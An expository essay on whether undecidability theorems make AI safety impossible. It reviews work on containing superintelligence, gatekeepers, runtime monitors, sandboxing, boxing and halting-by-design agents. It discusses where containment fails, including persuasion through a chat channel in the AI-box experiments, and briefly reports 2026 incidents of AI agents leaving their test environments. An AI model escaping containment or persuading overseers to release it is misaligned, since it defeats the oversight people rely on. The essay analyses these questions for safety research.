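# Do undecidability theorems show that AI safety is impossible?

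## What the undecidability theorems say, and the argument from them to AI safety

In the theory of computation, a yes/no question about infinitely many cases is undecidable when no single algorithm, or step-by-step procedure, answers every case correctly in finite time. The best-known example is the halting problem, the question of whether a given computer program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can answer this question for all programs. Kurt Gödel had proved a related theorem about the limits of mathematical proof in 1931, and in 1953 Henry Gordon Rice published a generalisation of Turing's result to almost every question about what programs compute.

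AI systems are programs, and whether one is safe is a question about what it will do. Writers on AI safety, the field that tries to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, have therefore applied the undecidability theorems to it. Some infer that no better engineering, patching or regulation can make AI safe. The theorems are proven, but writers disagree about how much they imply for AI safety, and much of the disagreement depends on exactly what Turing, Rice and Gödel proved.

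### The halting problem

Suppose a programmer claims to have written a halting checker, H, that takes the text of any program together with an input and always correctly outputs "halts" or "runs forever".

Anyone who has H can use it to build a second program, D. D takes the text of a program and uses H to check whether that program would halt if given its own text as input. If H outputs "halts", D loops forever, and if H outputs "runs forever", D halts. When D is run on its own text, it therefore does the opposite of what H outputs about it, so H is wrong about D. The argument doesn't depend on how H works inside, so every candidate for H fails on some program.

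Turing proved that for each checker there is a program that defeats it, but no single program defeats every checker. Consider two checkers, one that always prints "halts" and one that always prints "runs forever". Any single program with a single input either halts or doesn't, so one of the two is right about it, though nobody may know which. This is why "undecidable" describes infinite families of questions and never a question about one named program.

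### From halting to safety

To get from halting to safety, pick some forbidden act: deleting a certain file, say, or sending a launch command. Take any program P and write a new program Q around it:

```
Q:  1. run P with all its outputs blocked
    2. perform the forbidden act
```

Because its outputs are blocked, P cannot perform the forbidden act while it runs. Q reaches its second line only if P halts, so Q performs the act exactly when P halts.

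Suppose there were a universal checker, an algorithm that takes any program and always correctly says whether it is safe, meaning that it never performs the forbidden act. To find out whether P halts, we could write Q, which is a mechanical job, and give its text to the checker without running it. The checker would answer "unsafe" if P halts and "safe" if P runs forever, which would solve the halting problem. Turing showed that no algorithm can do this, so there is no universal checker. This kind of argument is called a reduction. A blog post, *The hard problem of hard alignment*, applies it to language models. It constructs a model that can advocate violence if and only if a chosen Turing machine (Turing's idealised computer, with unlimited memory) halts, and concludes that no "alignment oracle" for such models can exist.

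Rice's theorem extends the result to every property of programs that is both semantic and non-trivial. A property is semantic if it depends only on what outputs the program gives for what inputs, however the code is written. It is non-trivial if some programs have it and some lack it, a condition that is very easy to meet. Agarwal (2026) applies these conditions to AI in *No Certificate for Alignment*. She shows that alignment is non-trivial by giving a program that always outputs 1, which counts as aligned under her definition, and a program that always outputs 0, which doesn't. The theorem doesn't apply to "the code is under a thousand lines long", because that property isn't semantic, and it can be checked by counting lines.

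A universal checker would have to be both sound, meaning that it never approves an unsafe system, and complete, meaning that it approves every safe one. Either property is easy to achieve alone, since a checker that rejects everything is sound and one that approves everything is complete. Useful checkers are sound, and incomplete to a degree that people can tolerate. For example, a checker might approve a program only if its text contains no instruction that can perform the forbidden act. This checker is fast, and it is sound as long as the program can't rewrite itself or call on other code. It also rejects some safe programs, because they contain the instruction but never reach it. A programmer whose safe program is rejected can rewrite it until it passes, and Rice's theorem does not rule this out.

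Agarwal adds a third requirement, tractability, which means that the checker's running time grows only moderately (polynomially) with the size of the system. She argues that no checker has all three properties, though one can have any two. For neural networks of bounded size, some solvers are sound and complete but may take exponentially long, while other tools are sound and fast but cover only a limited range of inputs.

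Her proof that a fast and sound checker must be incomplete assumes that the checker can only feed inputs to the system and observe its outputs. In her toy example, the system is a single number θ between 0 and 1. It outputs 1 for every input above θ, and it counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. Systems with θ = 0.04 and θ = 0.06 behave identically except on inputs between those two values, so a checker whose test inputs all miss that gap cannot tell them apart. But a checker that can read θ needs only to compare it with 0.05 to decide whether the system is aligned. The proof therefore establishes a limit on testing from outside, but not on every fast checker.

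### One program and all programs

Even if no single checker is right about all programs, a particular program may still be provably safe. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it ever prints an odd number, because that property is semantic and non-trivial. But a program that reads a whole number and prints its double never prints an odd number, because twice any whole number is even. This one-line proof covers infinitely many inputs without testing any of them.

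The same gap appears in the abstract of *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024). The paper claims that no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary AI model is aligned, but also that there is an enumerable set of provably aligned AIs (one that a procedure could list item by item), which engineers would construct from operations already proved aligned. Both claims can be true because engineers can choose which program to build, so they don't need a checker that works on every program.

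The pessimist is owed something all the same, and it comes from Gödel. His first incompleteness theorem is about proof systems: sets of axioms and rules so explicit that a machine can check whether a given text is a valid proof. Gödel showed that if such a system is consistent and strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, there is a statement about numbers that it can neither prove nor refute. In the version that Wolchover (2026), in *What Do Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems Truly Mean?*, gives for general readers, there will always be true statements that don't follow from the axioms. (The condition about arithmetic matters. Some weaker systems, such as the arithmetic of addition without multiplication, are complete.)

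Something similar holds for safety. For any given sound proof system, meaning one that proves a program safe only if it is safe, there are particular safe programs that it cannot prove safe. Suppose instead that such a system could prove the safety of every safe program. Then we could check any program Q by alternating between running it for one step, to see whether it commits the forbidden act, and examining the next text in a list of all possible texts, to see whether it is a valid proof that Q is safe. We would eventually see the act if Q is unsafe or find a proof if Q is safe, so this procedure would be a universal checker, which cannot exist.

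This is a real limit, and a stronger proof system would move it without removing it. If someone added "Q is safe" as a new axiom, the enlarged system would still be sound, since the axiom is true, but the same argument would produce another such program. Whoever adds the axiom also needs some reason to believe it.

The unprovable programs that the reduction produces silently run some program P that never halts, though the proof system cannot prove that it never halts. Seen from outside, such a program does nothing forever. A one-line endless loop behaves the same way, and its safety is trivial to prove. The unprovability therefore comes from how the program is written, and anyone who wanted that behaviour could write a program that has it and can be proved safe.

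That trick works for any program Q. A monitor around Q compares each action with the forbidden act before letting it through, and shuts Q down if they match. The combination never performs the act, and proving this only requires reasoning about the monitor. If Q was already safe, the monitor never intervenes, and the combination behaves just as Q does, only slower. So for any act that a monitor can recognise in time, every safe program has a provably safe equivalent. But while a monitor can recognise a launch command, it can't recognise "an action that will lead to someone's death next year", and in some settings, such as an aircraft in flight, shutting the program down could itself do the damage. These serious difficulties come from the specification, the precise statement of what the system must not do, and they would remain even if Turing's theorem were false.

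The theorems therefore don't determine whether a program that engineers want is among the unprovable ones. Even if a proof exists, finding it may be hopeless when the system is large and messy and nobody designed it with proof in mind.

### "Within k steps", "never", and machines of finite size

Much of the difficulty comes from the word "never". Whether a program causes a specified harm within k steps, from a given starting point, is decidable for any k, because we can run it for k steps (in a sealed copy, if the harm is real) and check. This remains true if we ask about all possible inputs, because a program can read only a limited amount of input in k steps, which leaves finitely many cases to try. But asking whether a program never causes the harm sets no limit on the number of steps to check. Running the program long enough will reveal the harm if it ever occurs, but until then we can't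 tell by watching whether it will never occur or just hasn't occurred yet.

Strictly speaking, the halting problem is decidable for every computer anyone has built, because real computers have finite memory. A memory of n bits has 2ⁿ possible states. If a machine with no outside input has not halted after 2ⁿ steps, it must have returned to an earlier state, so it will repeat itself forever. Running the machine for 2ⁿ steps therefore settles whether it will ever halt. Agarwal makes a similar point about today's large language models. Because they have a fixed context window (the amount of text the model can take in at once) and finite numerical precision, they are not Turing-complete, which means they cannot carry out every possible computation, so Rice's theorem does not strictly apply to them.

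Many questions about finite machines are solvable in principle but intractable, meaning that in the worst case they need more time or memory than any real computer could have. One kilobyte of memory has 8,192 bits and so about 10²⁴⁶⁶ possible states. Testing every input also quickly becomes impractical as inputs get longer. A device that takes an 8-bit input has 256 possible inputs, which a student could test in an afternoon. According to lecture slides from the University of North Carolina at Greensboro, searching all 64-bit inputs would take 584 years on a machine doing a billion steps a second. Ten thousand such machines would take about three weeks. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000¹⁰⁰, or 10⁵⁰⁰, possible prompts of 100 tokens. A machine that had tested a billion prompts a second since the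 Big Bang would have tested fewer than 10²⁷.

No increase in speed or memory makes an undecidable question decidable. An intractable question can be answered in principle but takes too much time or memory in the worst case, and people often get around this by accepting approximate answers, exploiting the structure of the particular case, or choosing designs that are easy to analyse. The figure of 10⁵⁰⁰ rules out trying every prompt, but it doesn't by itself rule out a proof that covers every prompt. The doubling program has infinitely many inputs, and a proof can still cover them all. Whether anyone can find such proofs for large neural networks is a separate and difficult question.

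### The argument in three steps

The inference from these theorems to AI safety goes roughly like this:

1. No universal checker exists.
2. So nobody can guarantee the safety of the AI system in question.
3. So engineering, patching and regulation cannot make AI safe.

The first step is a theorem, provided that "safe" has a precise meaning and the programs have unlimited memory. The second step moves from a claim about all programs to a claim about one. Its conclusion might still be true of a particular AI system, but it would need support from facts about that system. The third step needs a further premise, that a system without a guarantee is not safe. The theorems count against this premise, because the programs in the last few pages whose safety can't be proved are all safe. The argument is then left with a judgement, rather than a mathematical result, that the risk without a guarantee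 is too high to accept. That judgement may well be right for some systems.

Few authors assert all three steps. The main scholarly source is Brcic and Yampolskiy's *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021), a survey that sorts more than forty results by mechanism. It lists the results of Gödel, Turing and Rice under "deduction", separately from "intractability", along with Löb's theorem (roughly, that a consistent formal system cannot in general prove its own soundness). Brcic and Yampolskiy treat the impossibility of verifying software, or the behaviour of intelligent agents, as a corollary of Rice's theorem. They say in their discussion that such limits rule out "100% guarantees of security", and add in their conclusion that "probabilistic guarantees are attainable". They therefore assert a strong form of the second step but do not assert the third.

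They argue that a complete guarantee is impossible because deductive systems have limits and because AI operates in a physical world whose axioms nobody knows. For the reasons above, the first reason does not support that conclusion. The second is better, because a proof is about a model of the system and its surroundings, and the model may be wrong. But this problem also applies to bridges, and it does not depend on Turing's or Rice's theorems.

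Haider, in *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, takes much the same position on superintelligent systems. She argues against the possibility of "complete control", which she defines as the ability to predict everything an AI does and to ensure that it meets safety requirements in all possible scenarios. She draws on Gödel, Löb and a 2021 proof that no algorithm can contain a superintelligence. She uses Gödel mostly as an analogy. An AI that receives the order "Disobey this order" can neither obey nor disobey it, and she infers from this that explicit control as such is flawed. The example shows that some orders are impossible to follow, but it doesn't show that this is true of consistent orders. Haider doesn't take the third step either. She recommends risk management, with formal verification (mathematical proof that a system meets a specification) as one of its tools.

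Popular versions of the argument are looser. *The hard problem of hard alignment* shows that no oracle can decide whether an arbitrary language model will ever advocate violence, then calls it "a mathematical fact" that preventing such output is impossible. But preventing the output doesn't require an oracle that works for every model, since a model that can print only digits will never advocate violence. The post also warns against a "glib reading" of Rice's theorem on which there would be no point in doing anything. Posts on AI-risk forums make the same argument from the halting problem to Rice's theorem to AI. Some acknowledge a few lines later that restricted systems can have formal guarantees, which concedes much of the argument's second step.

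*Sounding the Alarm on AI Alignment*, an opinion piece in OpEdNews, moves within a few paragraphs from the claim that a universal safety checker is impossible to "a proof that alignment is impossible". It acknowledges that banks and car makers also run software without guarantees, but replies that an AI failure could spread much further than a bug in a bank. It then calculates that with 500 independent ways to go wrong, each with a 1 in 500 chance, the probability of at least one failure is over 60%. The arithmetic is correct, but this argument depends on probability and stakes, and would be just as strong or as weak if the halting problem were decidable. The piece ends by asking for checks and balances that constrain AI systems while they act, which is hard to reconcile with the third step.

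Yampolskiy comes closest to asserting that AI safety is impossible. Berlinski's *Is the AI control problem insoluble?* quotes him as saying that the control problem "is not solvable", and that anything less than 100 percent safety is insufficient when humanity's existence is at stake. But he adds that AI becomes safer in proportion to the effort put into making it safe.

### The press reports of October 2026

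In early October 2026, RBC-Ukraine reported that fundamental mathematical limits prevent AI from being 100 percent predictable and safe, citing a study in *Transactions of the American Mathematical Society*. A second Ukrainian site ran the same story under the title *Невозможность создания абсолютно безопасного ИИ доказана математически* ("The impossibility of creating absolutely safe AI is proved mathematically"). Neither article gives the study's authors, title or date.

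Rice published his theorem in that journal in 1953. Both articles mention the theorem and date it correctly, but they attribute the whole story, including the part about AI, to an unnamed study in the journal. The most likely explanation is that a reference to Rice's paper became "a study" in retelling, although the articles give too little detail to rule out a more recent one. Rice's paper can't be the source for everything in them, since they also discuss a quantum search algorithm from 1996. A few weeks earlier, RBC-Ukraine's *Межа суперінтелекту* ("The limit of superintelligence") had correctly presented the halting problem and Rice's theorem as old results.

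The October articles also barely distinguish intractability from undecidability. Their first obstacle is the travelling-salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. They report that 20 cities would take a computer 77 years, which is about right for a machine that tries all 2.4 quintillion orderings at a billion a second. But a textbook method that stores the best partial route for each subset of cities needs some 400 million steps, which would take under a second at the same speed. Scientific American's *Traveling Salesman* separates two questions that the articles merge. One is whether some method solves every case quickly, which most mathematicians doubt. The other is whether a given case, even one with 100,000 cities, is too hard to solve in practice.

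Their safety example is even weaker. Six safety parameters with ten settings each give a million combinations, which would take a thousandth of a second to check at a billion checks a second. The solvers that Agarwal describes prove properties of particular neural networks, within stated bounds, although both articles say that scientists have given up on proving safety mathematically and now rely on limited tests.

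## The 2021 proof that a superintelligence cannot be contained

Haider draws on a containment proof by six researchers, who posted a first version in 2016 and published it in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in January 2021. They take the word "superintelligence" from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who uses it for an entity smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. The Max Planck Society announced in its press release, *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*, that controlling such an entity would be "fundamentally impossible". The central theorem is correct, but it proves much less than that.

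### Harm, Control and HaltHarm

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) models a superintelligent machine as a program R that receives an input D, representing the state of the world, and acts on the world according to its output. The paper assumes, for the sake of argument, that someone has defined harm precisely. The harming problem is to find a function Harm(R, D) that returns TRUE if running R on D will harm humans and FALSE if it won't. The containment problem is to find a function Control(R, D) that first calls Harm and lets R run on D only if Harm returns FALSE.

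To show that no algorithm computes Harm, they write a program that takes a Turing machine T and an input I for it:

```
HaltHarm(T, I):  1. execute T(I)
                 2. execute HarmHumans()
```

HarmHumans() is an explicit operation that harms people and finishes in finite time. T can't hurt anyone while it runs, because a Turing machine has no contact with the outside world. HaltHarm therefore does harm exactly when T halts on I. This is the usual reduction from the halting problem, except that HaltHarm is a single fixed program and only its input varies.

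Control depends on Harm, so if no algorithm computes Harm, Control can't work. Writing Control differently wouldn't help as long as it had to allow or refuse R before R started, because its outputs would themselves solve the harming problem.

"Superintelligence Cannot be Contained" also claims that any solution to the harming problem must simulate R in isolation. The claim is false in general, and the proof doesn't need it. For example, anyone who reads a program that only doubles a number can see, without running it, that it never calls HarmHumans().

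Iyad Rahwan, a co-author, describes the difficulty differently in the press release. He says the containment algorithm might stall, and nobody could then tell whether it was still analysing the threat or had stopped in order to contain the AI. But under the paper's definition, R doesn't start until Harm has returned FALSE. If Harm ran forever, R would never start, so it would be useless but safe.

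### The assumption about superintelligence

So far the result is about arbitrary programs. Yampolskiy, who believes that powerful AI can't be contained, notes in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) that the paper proves its claim "only for arbitrary programs". *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* extends the result to superintelligence by assuming that R can simulate a universal Turing machine, which can run any other Turing machine from a description of it. It also assumes that D includes every input a universal machine can take, and that R's programming language contains HarmHumans(). The paper infers that a superintelligent machine is in effect a superset of all Turing machines, so containing it would mean solving the harming problem for all of them.

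As worded, this assumption is too weak to support the conclusion. An interpreter could read a description of any Turing machine, run it, and print "done" if the run ends. Suppose the interpreter is written in a language that includes HarmHumans(), but never calls that function. It can simulate a universal Turing machine and accepts all the required inputs, yet it harms nobody on any input. The proof works only if the superintelligence runs whatever program its input contains and lets that program's harmful operations take effect.

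An engineer who had to approve HaltHarm would need no algorithm to see that it is dangerous, and would refuse after reading its second line. But no algorithm can sort all of HaltHarm's inputs into harmful and harmless ones.

If a fixed machine R does no harm on any input, then Harm(R, D) is FALSE for every D, and a one-line program that always prints FALSE computes it correctly. So for a fixed R, the harming problem can be undecidable only if R harms people on some inputs. Proving that a particular R is harmless is a separate problem, and Gödel's limits do apply to it.

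Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues seem to have become more careful over time. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016) called containment impossible in principle, but the journal version says this only of "total containment". A new passage in the journal version explains that no single algorithm solves every instance of the problem and that, at best, people will have to accept an "arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate". Even this may seem worse than it is, since a sound checker errs only by refusing harmless programs.

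In both versions, Alfonseca and colleagues also point out that people run billions of programs without any proof that opening a phone app won't set off a chain of events that ends in nuclear war. They doubt that the same practical confidence would be justified for a superintelligence, but they write that computability theory "cannot answer this question", which is a much more cautious position than the one in the press release.

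### Recognising a superintelligence

The paper also uses Rice's theorem to claim that we may not even know when superintelligent machines have arrived, because "displays superintelligence" is a non-trivial property of programs.

If the property is also semantic, the theorem does rule out an algorithm that reads the text of any program and always correctly reports whether the program is superintelligent. But nobody has ever recognised ability that way. People learned that computers had overtaken them at chess by watching computers win. An examiner who gives a machine a week to solve a list of hard problems is asking whether it will solve them within a fixed number of steps, and can find out by running it. The examiner could still be misled, for instance if the machine failed on purpose or was good at little besides the listed problems, but these are ordinary problems of test design.

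The paper illustrates the practical difficulty with busy beavers. Take all Turing machines with n states (internal settings) and two symbols that start on a blank tape and eventually halt. The busy beaver is the one that leaves the most marks. No algorithm can identify it for every n. When the paper appeared, mathematicians knew the answer only for n below 5. The five-state record, set in 1989, was 4,098 marks after 47,176,870 steps, and nobody had yet proved whether about 40 machines run forever. A superintelligence would have far more states, so the authors think it reasonable to expect that judging whether it is harmful would be even harder.

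In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled the five-state case. It proved that the 1989 machine is the winner and checked the proof with the proof assistant Coq. The general problem is still undecidable, but people solved this instance with arguments tailored to the remaining machines. The authors themselves observe that undecidability here means only that the method has to become more complex without limit as n grows, so the answer for a given n may still be within reach. This is a fair warning about very large systems. It is less useful as a guide to systems that engineers design, because the hard five-state machines are left over from a search through every possible machine, and nobody chose them for being easy to understand.

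### The reply from Cambridge

Many popular summaries presented the paper as a refutation of the whole idea of safe complex AI. On 25 February 2021, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge published *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, which makes two main objections.

One familiar objection is that the theorem is about arbitrary programs, while engineers want to know about particular ones. The reply compares this to mathematics, where no procedure can prove or refute every statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof.

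This is right, but it doesn't fully answer the 2021 proof, because HaltHarm is itself a particular program. If a superintelligence resembled HaltHarm, someone could know exactly which program it was and still have no general method for telling which inputs lead to harm.

The other objection, from CSER, is that the proof depends on the AI being able to run arbitrary programs, and engineers could build one that doesn't. The problems that people want solved aren't arbitrary, so even an AI that surpassed humans at all the tasks they routinely face wouldn't need this ability. The 2021 paper quotes Turing's remark that a man with paper, pencil and rubber is in effect a universal machine. CSER points out that we still don't regard people as unpredictable in principle, because they have reasons for the calculations they choose to do. Others propose a different restriction, which is to build AI systems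 so that they always halt.

According to the reply, complex programs can still have unintended consequences, and this is a great potential source of risk.

### Agents that write and run code

Alfonseca and colleagues have a natural reply to this, part of which is already in their paper. They argue that a machine meant to help with epidemics, poverty and climate change needs a Turing-complete language, powerful sensors and the state of the world as its input, and that formal verification can't handle such a machine. They could now add that AI agents routinely write and run programs. An agent that will write and run any program, or run any script a user gives it, does execute arbitrary subroutines.

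The point about languages is weak, because Python is Turing-complete and many Python programs are still easy to verify. The point about agents is better. If an agent runs every script it receives, and the scripts can do harm, then no algorithm can tell for every script whether harm will follow. The paper's assumption and conclusion are both true for this agent.

But the same result applies to an ordinary laptop. Cloud companies rent computers to strangers who may run any program they like. The companies restrict what each program can access rather than solving the harming problem before each job.

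An agent could also submit each program it writes to a gatekeeper before running it. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, studies this arrangement, using the HaltHarm construction with "open the safe" as the forbidden act. He allows the gatekeeper any finite rulebook, provided that each approval comes with evidence that a machine can check in finite time. He shows that every such rulebook, if it never approves an unsafe program, misses some safe ones. Here is one that it misses:

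> Search for evidence under this rulebook that I am safe. If you find any, open the safe.

If the rulebook approved this program, the program would find the evidence and open the safe, so the approval would be wrong. A sound rulebook therefore never approves it. The program then searches forever and never opens the safe, so it is safe but unapproved. It is only slightly longer than the rulebook's checking procedure.

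That program has no practical use, but some hard cases are less artificial. Pérez-Acle describes a program that goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens the safe if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. It is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture, unsettled since the eighteenth century, is true. A mathematical agent might reasonably run the search. Only opening the safe makes the program a safety problem, and a gatekeeper could approve the search but refuse that step. From simulations on 2.2 million random programs, he concludes that the obstruction is "adversarial rather than typical". However, random programs are a poor stand-in for the ones agents write, and a hostile agent or user might look for adversarial cases.

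The 2021 argument is about a machine that runs arbitrary programs, so it doesn't apply to an agent that runs only programs a sound gatekeeper has approved. Such an agent can still write code in a general-purpose language and revise a program after a refusal. How much useful work it would lose depends on the programs it needs, and I don't think anyone can work that out from a theorem.

### Fox on traits of machines

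Rice's theorem applies only to semantic properties, and Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, argues that being contained is probably not one of them. Fox calls any set of Turing machines a trait. A trait is semantic if, whenever it includes a machine, it also includes every other machine that computes the same function, meaning every machine that gives the same outputs for the same inputs. Otherwise it is syntactic. Doubling every number is a semantic trait, while having twelve states is syntactic, since adding an idle state to a machine changes the count but not the function. Fox then shows that every non-trivial semantic trait is undecidable, which is Rice's theorem restated for machines.

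In his definition, a contained machine must not leak classified information through its outputs or through the way it computes them. If a machine M is contained, we can build a machine N that writes a launch code on its tape, erases it, and then does exactly what M does. N computes the same function as M, but it isn't contained, because anyone who watched its tape could read the code. Containment is therefore a syntactic trait.

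Morality may also require speed. Fox imagines an autonomous bus full of schoolchildren that has less than a second to choose between driving off a bluff, hitting a cyclist and hitting a car. A machine that reaches the right decision too late isn't much use, so he conjectures that moral machines must meet some time limit. Any machine can be slowed down without changing its outputs, so any non-trivial trait with a time limit is syntactic. He concludes that Rice's theorem doesn't show either trait to be undecidable.

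Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that the relevant properties are "precisely semantic" because safety concerns what a system does, not its source code. Whether he or Fox is right depends on the definition of harm. He is right if harm can come only from outputs, and Fox is right if a secret held in memory or a late answer counts as harm.

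A trait can fall outside Rice's theorem and still be undecidable, as Fox himself says, so falling outside it matters less than one might expect. For example, "has an even number of states and halts on every input" is syntactic but no easier to decide than halting, because adding an idle state to a machine with an odd number of states makes the number even without changing whether the machine halts. The main theorem of the 2021 paper doesn't rely on Rice's theorem. It uses the reduction directly, which can also work on syntactic traits.

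It works, for instance, on moral machines with a time limit, if the limit grows with the length of the input. Build a machine that spends most of the allowed time simulating T on I, then gives an immoral answer if T has halted and a moral one if it hasn't. This machine always answers in time, and because longer inputs allow longer simulations, it gives an immoral answer to some input exactly when T halts on I. An algorithm that recognised all moral machines would therefore solve the halting problem. (Pérez-Acle uses nearly the same device for programs that must always answer.) The bus is different, because its sensors can deliver only a limited amount of data in a second. There are therefore finitely many cases to check, so given a definition of a moral answer, the question would be decidable, though perhaps intractable.

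So Fox is right that the appeal to Rice's theorem fails under his definitions, and this damages the claim about recognising superintelligence, which rests on that theorem alone. It doesn't show that a universal checker is possible, and Fox doesn't claim that it does. He leaves open whether these traits are decidable until someone defines them better, and gives reasons to suspect that containment is undecidable after all. He also agrees with Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, that people don't have to control an arbitrary machine, since they decide what goes into the machines they build. But he worries that current systems are so opaque that people may be losing this advantage.

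### Predicting harm and limiting reach

In the 2021 proof, before R starts, Control must determine whether R will do harm. Containment in the everyday sense doesn't require this prediction, just as a prison wall works even if no one can predict which prisoners will try to escape.

The monitor described earlier, which blocks a forbidden act as it is about to happen, works on the paper's own example. HaltHarm first executes T(I), which may run forever, and then calls HarmHumans(). If the monitor blocks that call, HaltHarm does no harm either way, so nobody has to find out whether T(I) halts. Alfonseca and colleagues list this kind of measure as "boxing" in their survey of Bostrom's proposals, but their theorem is about prediction and doesn't apply to it.

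Prediction doesn't even save time in the worst case. Suppose programs may run for at most an hour, so a checker can settle every case by running a sealed copy. Pérez-Acle proves that no checker that is always right can be much faster than that on every program. His counterexample is a program that runs the checker on its own text and then does the opposite of what the checker predicted, so any verdict that arrives well within the hour is wrong. A sandbox, which runs the program and blocks the forbidden operation, takes about as long and doesn't require a prediction.

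Blocking works less well for secrets. A monitor can stop a program from opening a safe because that is a single event. Whether a published report depends on a secret is a question about two runs of the program, one for each version of the secret. If only one run has published a sentence so far, the other may still publish it or may never do so. Pérez-Acle shows that no procedure can confirm every leak of this kind, and that none can confirm every absence of a leak. Limiting what the program can reach still helps, but the limit has to apply before the program has access to the secret.

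The larger difficulty is that HarmHumans() isn't an instruction on any real computer. An operator can cut off a network or a robot arm, but the remaining channels may be enough to do harm. Fox mentions experiments in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI-safety researcher, played a confined AI and used a chat window to try to persuade a human gatekeeper to let him out. He succeeded in three of five attempts. Fox takes this as a reason to suspect that containment is undecidable, but it seems to me a reason to think only that containment is hard, because a gatekeeper can give in without any limit of computation being involved.

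Narrowing the AI's channels of communication makes it harder for the AI to persuade people, but also makes it less useful. Alfonseca and colleagues discuss a box that allows only yes-or-no answers and, at the extreme, a Faraday cage that blocks all signals and so removes all the AI's benefits. The press release also describes walling off the AI as possible but with serious drawbacks. Gumbau Mezquita counts boxing among the measures that give up generality, speed or exactness, and presents these sacrifices as structural. That may be true, but it implies that some kind of containment is possible if we accept those sacrifices.

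Containment can also fail because of flaws in how it is set up. The developers involved in the 2026 incidents in which AI agents left their test environments reported causes such as misconfigured tests and gaps in network controls, but did not cite undecidability.

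## Systems built to halt, and systems that rewrite themselves

Engineers who can't check every program can still choose which programs to build. In a 2024 preprint, Melo and colleagues proposed building AI systems only from parts with proven properties, forcing every system to halt, and replacing any output that breaks the rules. The journal version, *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025), develops the proposal further.

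Melo and his co-authors address inner alignment, the problem of whether a finished system pursues the right objective. They set aside outer alignment, the problem of writing that objective down, by assuming there is a judge, a computable function J(i, o) that returns True if the output o is an acceptable response to the input i. A model is aligned if J returns True for its output on every input.

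No algorithm can decide this for arbitrary models, even if it is given J. Melo and his co-authors prove this with Turing's argument, replacing halting with alignment.

### The judge filter

A feed-forward neural network passes its input through a fixed number of layers, so it always halts. For inputs of a fixed length, alignment can then be decided by applying J to the output for every input, but this is infeasible at any realistic size.

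Melo and colleagues therefore suggest filtering the network's outputs instead of checking the network itself. The filter applies J to each output, passes the output on if J returns True, and otherwise substitutes another output that J accepts.

Suppose a network controls a heater. Its input is the room temperature and its output is the heater's power. J returns True for any power from 0 to 2,000 watts when the room is at or below 25 °C, but only for 0 watts when the room is warmer. The stand-in is 0 watts, which J accepts at any temperature.

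| Room temperature | Network's output | J | Filtered output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 °C | 1,200 W | True | 1,200 W |
| 22 °C | 2,600 W | False | 0 W |
| 27 °C | 300 W | False | 0 W |
| 30 °C | 0 W | True | 0 W |

The filtered system obeys the rule on every input, whatever the network computes, because it outputs either a value that J accepted or 0 watts. But the room at 22 °C gets no heat, even though J would have allowed 2,000 watts. It would be better to replace a rejected output with the nearest permitted value. In the paper's own example, a network reports its confidence that a picture shows a cat, and the filter clips an output of 1.3 to 1.

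The filter makes inner alignment almost trivial because so much is assumed of the judge, J. J must halt on every pair of input and output. Every input must also have an acceptable output, and a bus that can only choose what to hit may not have one. Most importantly, J must judge outputs correctly, and the paper acknowledges that defining J is the main practical difficulty. The paper compares the filter to classifiers that AI developers train to detect and block harmful outputs. The two-case proof still works with a learned judge, but it proves only that the classifier accepted each output.

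### Agents in a loop

A language model writes one token at a time until it produces an end marker, which it may never do. Developers therefore limit the number of tokens, so that each call to the model halts. An agent is a program that calls the model repeatedly, feeding the results back in, until the model outputs that the task is done. The model may never output this, so the agent may run forever. If J applies to the agent's final result, J then has no input.

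How much this matters depends on what J has to evaluate. If every action has to pass J before it takes effect, no rejected action happens, whether or not the loop ends. But accepted actions can still add up to harm. Suppose an agent pays invoices and J accepts any payment up to €500. In an endless loop, the total paid could grow without limit. A counter that stops the agent after 100 payments limits the total to €50,000. If J also checked the whole payment history, it could enforce the same limit without the agent having to halt. Halting is essential when only the finished product can be judged, as with the design of a bridge.

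Melo and colleagues propose either a global step counter or a parameter inside the model that eventually forces it into a final state, which no later input can make it leave. They write that guaranteed halting makes alignment decidable. This is true if the limit is a fixed number of steps, because there are then only finitely many cases to check, but not if the limit may grow with the input. The moral machines discussed earlier always halt within a limit of that second kind, yet no algorithm can recognise them all.

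Even with a fixed limit, checking all the cases may be intractable. The paper suggests keeping the task to around 2⁸⁰ steps, rather than 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, and allowing perhaps 32 final states, few enough for specialists to analyse each one. At a billion steps a second, 2⁸⁰ steps would take one machine 38 million years and a million machines 38 years. In practice, a designer would have to rely on the system's structure, as the filter does.

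They also propose to make halting part of the system's objective. An agent that reaches state s at time t would receive R(s) − C(t), where R is the reward and C is a cost that eventually exceeds any possible reward. They say this guarantees halting, but it does so only if the agent maximises that quantity and can gain by stopping. Getting a system to pursue the objective it was given is the inner alignment problem again, so an external counter is safer. A system that halts need not be aligned, as they acknowledge, and it could do damage in its first step.

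### Trakhtenbrot's theorem

Gumbau Mezquita replies that restricting AI to finite machines that halt only moves the difficulty elsewhere. He relies on a theorem about finite structures that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950. In logic, a structure is a collection of objects with relations between them, such as a set of people and the relation "is taller than". Sentences in first-order logic can include the phrases "every object" and "some object". Trakhtenbrot proved that no algorithm can list all the first-order sentences that are true in every finite structure.

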